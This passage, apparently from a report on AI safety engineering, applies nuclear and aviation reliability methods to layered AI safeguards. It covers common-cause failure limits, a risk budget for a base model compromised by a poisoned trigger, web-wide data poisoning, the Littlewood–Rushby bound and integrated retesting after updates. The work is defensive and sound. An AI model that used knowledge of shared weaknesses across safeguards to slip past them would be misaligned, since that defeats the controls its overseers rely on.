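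In the running example, the claimed miss rate of one in a million is ten times lower than ONR would normally accept even for a simple system. AI safeguards are complex and novel and may face attackers, so 1 in 1,000 looks like the closest fit, which implies a catastrophe about once in 1,000 years. That limit is cautious if β is 0.05, since the joint miss rate is then 5 in 10,000. If β is 0.46, as for the two AI judges, the joint miss rate is 4.6 in 1,000, and even the loosest of the three limits is too optimistic.

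A limit on the combined miss rate a budget can claim also removes the incentive to add similar layers. If two safeguards each miss 1 in 100, multiplying their miss rates gives 1 in 10,000. That is already below a limit of 1 in 1,000, so a third safeguard of the same kind earns no credit.

When common causes keep a system from reaching the required reliability, ONR expects at least two independent safety measures. If each of two groups of safeguards is limited to a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, an engineer can multiply the two figures to get one in a million only if no common cause can affect both groups. A second group of AI filters would have difficulty meeting this condition, but a restriction on which machines an agent can connect to would have a better chance.

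The number may not stay where it is now. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition issued for consultation, gives no figure in its principle on common-cause failure. ONR states there that common-cause failure limits a system's reliability however many redundant parts it has, and that claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and segregation. The 2023 guidance still warns inspectors against unrealistic claims for redundant systems and expects engineers to apply and justify a common-cause cut-off.

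Without a default figure, each plant owner has to justify its own, which is workable where decades of failure records exist. AI developers have no such records, so a default limit would probably be more useful to an AI regulator than to a pump regulator.

### A separate budget line for shared causes

A general limit covers all shared causes with one figure. If a developer can name a shared cause, it can have its own line in the budget. Suppose that c is the probability that the base model is compromised, for example by a poisoned trigger, in a way that defeats every safeguard built on it. Extending Sakharov's formula for two barriers to three safeguards gives a joint miss rate of

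c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the miss rates when the base model is sound.

In the running example, each safeguard misses 1 in 100. If c is 1 in 1,000, the result depends on how many of the safeguards use the compromised model:

| How the three safeguards are built | From the compromised model | From separate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three on one base model | 1,000 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,001 in a million |
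| Two on one base model, and one set of rules that uses no model | 10 in a million | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |

Replacing one AI filter with equally accurate rules reduces the risk by a factor of 91. If each of the three safeguards used a different base model, and an attacker had a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of compromising each, the total risk would be about 1.3 in a million.

A developer can also start from the total risk budget and divide it between the shared cause and separate misses. If each gets half of a one-in-a-million budget, each of three safeguards can miss up to 1 in 126, a rate that a few hundred clean test cases can support. But the chance of a compromised base model must be below 1 in 2 million, and no ordinary test could establish that.

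The budget also has to specify what period c covers. A compromised model stays compromised, so c applies once per base model rather than once per year. If the developer keeps one base model for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 1 in 990. If it switches to a new base model every year, and each has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, the chance is about 1 in 100.

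One weakness of the method is that the budget covers only the causes someone has thought of. For example, poisoned text on the web could reach base models from every company. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that would raise the total risk for three different base models from 1.3 to about 101 in a million. Replacing one of the models with rules would cut the added risk from 100 in a million to 1 in a million.

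The remaining misses may not be independent either. If 2 per cent of threats are hard for every safeguard, as in the earlier example, separate misses contribute 2,500 in a million, more than the compromised model does. The developer should then use the measured joint miss rate for that part of the budget instead of the product of the individual miss rates.

The value of c is a judgement, because there is no record of compromised base models to estimate it from. The advantage over plain multiplication is that the judgement appears in the budget, where a regulator can challenge it.

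### Multiplying by the chance that a proof is wrong

An engineer can't multiply the miss rates of two safeguards that tend to miss the same threats. In 2012, Bev Littlewood, who developed the covariance formula with Miller, and the computer scientist John Rushby showed that the engineer can multiply a different pair of numbers instead.

They consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and almost certainly contains faults, so engineers estimate p_A, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no faults at all. For B they estimate p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument runs as follows:

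- The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
- B can fail only if it is imperfect. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
- Whether B is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If A fails today, the demand was probably a hard one, but this doesn't change whether B contains a fault.
- The two events are therefore independent once p_A and p_B are known, and the system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B.

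The third step doesn't work with B's miss rate, because a hard demand makes B more likely to miss. The result is also cautious, because it allows for an imperfect B that fails every time A does.

Suppose channel A is the stack of three AI safeguards in the running example, with a β of 0.05 and a joint miss rate of 5 in 10,000. Channel B is a small program that lets an agent send data only to approved addresses, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault. The risk is then at most 5 in a million. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million would require reducing the chance of a fault in B to 1 in 500. The engineer needs to know how often the three AI safeguards fail together, but not why.

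This figure is an average over a 99 in 100 chance that B never fails and a 1 in 100 chance that the system may fail as often as A does, about once in 2,000 years. More years of operation won't make a faulty B safe, so a regulator who accepts the average is relying on the quality of the proof.

Littlewood and Rushby also address what happens when p_A and p_B are themselves uncertain. The same error can make both estimates too low, for example if the engineers misunderstood what the system has to prevent. They put this doubt into a third number, C, the probability that A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

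C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the average estimates if no such shared error exists. If C is 1 in 10,000, the risk in the example rises from 5 to about 105 in a million. The formula has the same shape as the budget with a separate line for a compromised base model, and C is just as hard to estimate. A specification that permits the harm, which several correct proofs can share, is an obvious candidate for C.

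The argument also requires a channel that could plausibly be perfect. Nobody can show this for a language model that judges whether text is harmful, so B has to be a simple mechanism that enforces a precise rule. The approved-address program does not stop an agent from giving a dangerous answer in a chat, so p_B is 1 for that threat. The method therefore works much better for limiting an agent's actions than for judging content.

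*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division in self-driving vehicles. Machine learning drives the vehicle, while a safety layer uses a conventional laser-ranging detector. The geometry guarantees that the detector finds any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases linearly with distance. In an earlier design, the safety layer stopped the vehicle whenever the machine-learning layer missed such an obstacle, which made the driving very cautious. In the new design, the safety layer first sends back the limits that the proposed action broke, so that the machine-learning layer can propose another action, which the verified check can still override.

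Bansal and colleagues prove that the vehicle always takes a safe action if the following assumptions hold:

- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The vehicle starts in a state from which a safe action is always available.
- The safety layer operates within the conditions for which its designers verified it.

The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is.

The design also lets the safety layer use some machine-learning outputs, such as the position of the lane, a practice designers usually forbid. Bansal and colleagues call a function independent of the obstacle detector if no information passes between them in either direction, even indirectly. Under that definition, two functions that read the same sensor count as independent, although a dirty sensor could cause errors in both. Analysts who use the definition in a probability calculation would still need to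 check for such shared causes.

### Testing the whole stack after every change

Testing the assembled stack measures its joint miss rate directly, so it doesn't have to be calculated from separate figures. According to ONR, nuclear operators test components and systems first, then run integrated tests, and update the safety case with the results. AI developers have an extra reason to run integrated tests, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker beat an assembled stack more often than tests of its parts predicted.

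Such a result applies only to the versions tested. ONR expects that modifications to equipment won't unacceptably degrade the evidence that it works. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever a model, its vendor or its fine-tuning changes, and reporting the result separately for each class of fault, because two models can fail independently on one class and together on another. Developers should also keep the test cases confidential and replace them regularly, since an attacker who learns them can design attacks around them.

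Recent changes at NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, had exposed a hidden fault in the software of its main flight server, Ashmore and colleagues report. When someone's action triggered the fault, the server shut down, and so did the backup because it ran the same software. The failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

Developers can reduce this danger by updating one safeguard at a time and testing the stack before they update the next. A faulty update then reaches only one layer. Keeping an older version alongside the new one may also add some diversity at little expense, as Ashmore and colleagues suggest for aircraft software, unless the new version fixes a safety problem. For AI, the benefit would probably be small, because successive models from one company share much of their training.

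Developers should also retest the stack whenever they find an unannounced change in their logs, such as the model substitutions in Yang's main run.

A developer who updates a safeguard four times a year, and counts only tests of the current stack, would need about 12 million clean cases a year to keep supporting a claimed miss rate of one in a million. Checking for a serious loss of independence takes far fewer cases, since a few thousand representative ones can disprove a badly wrong budget. Developers can also count the cases that only one safeguard stopped, which are much more common than total failures and at least as informative about weakening protection. A sudden increase in these cases after an update is a good reason to go back to the previous version.
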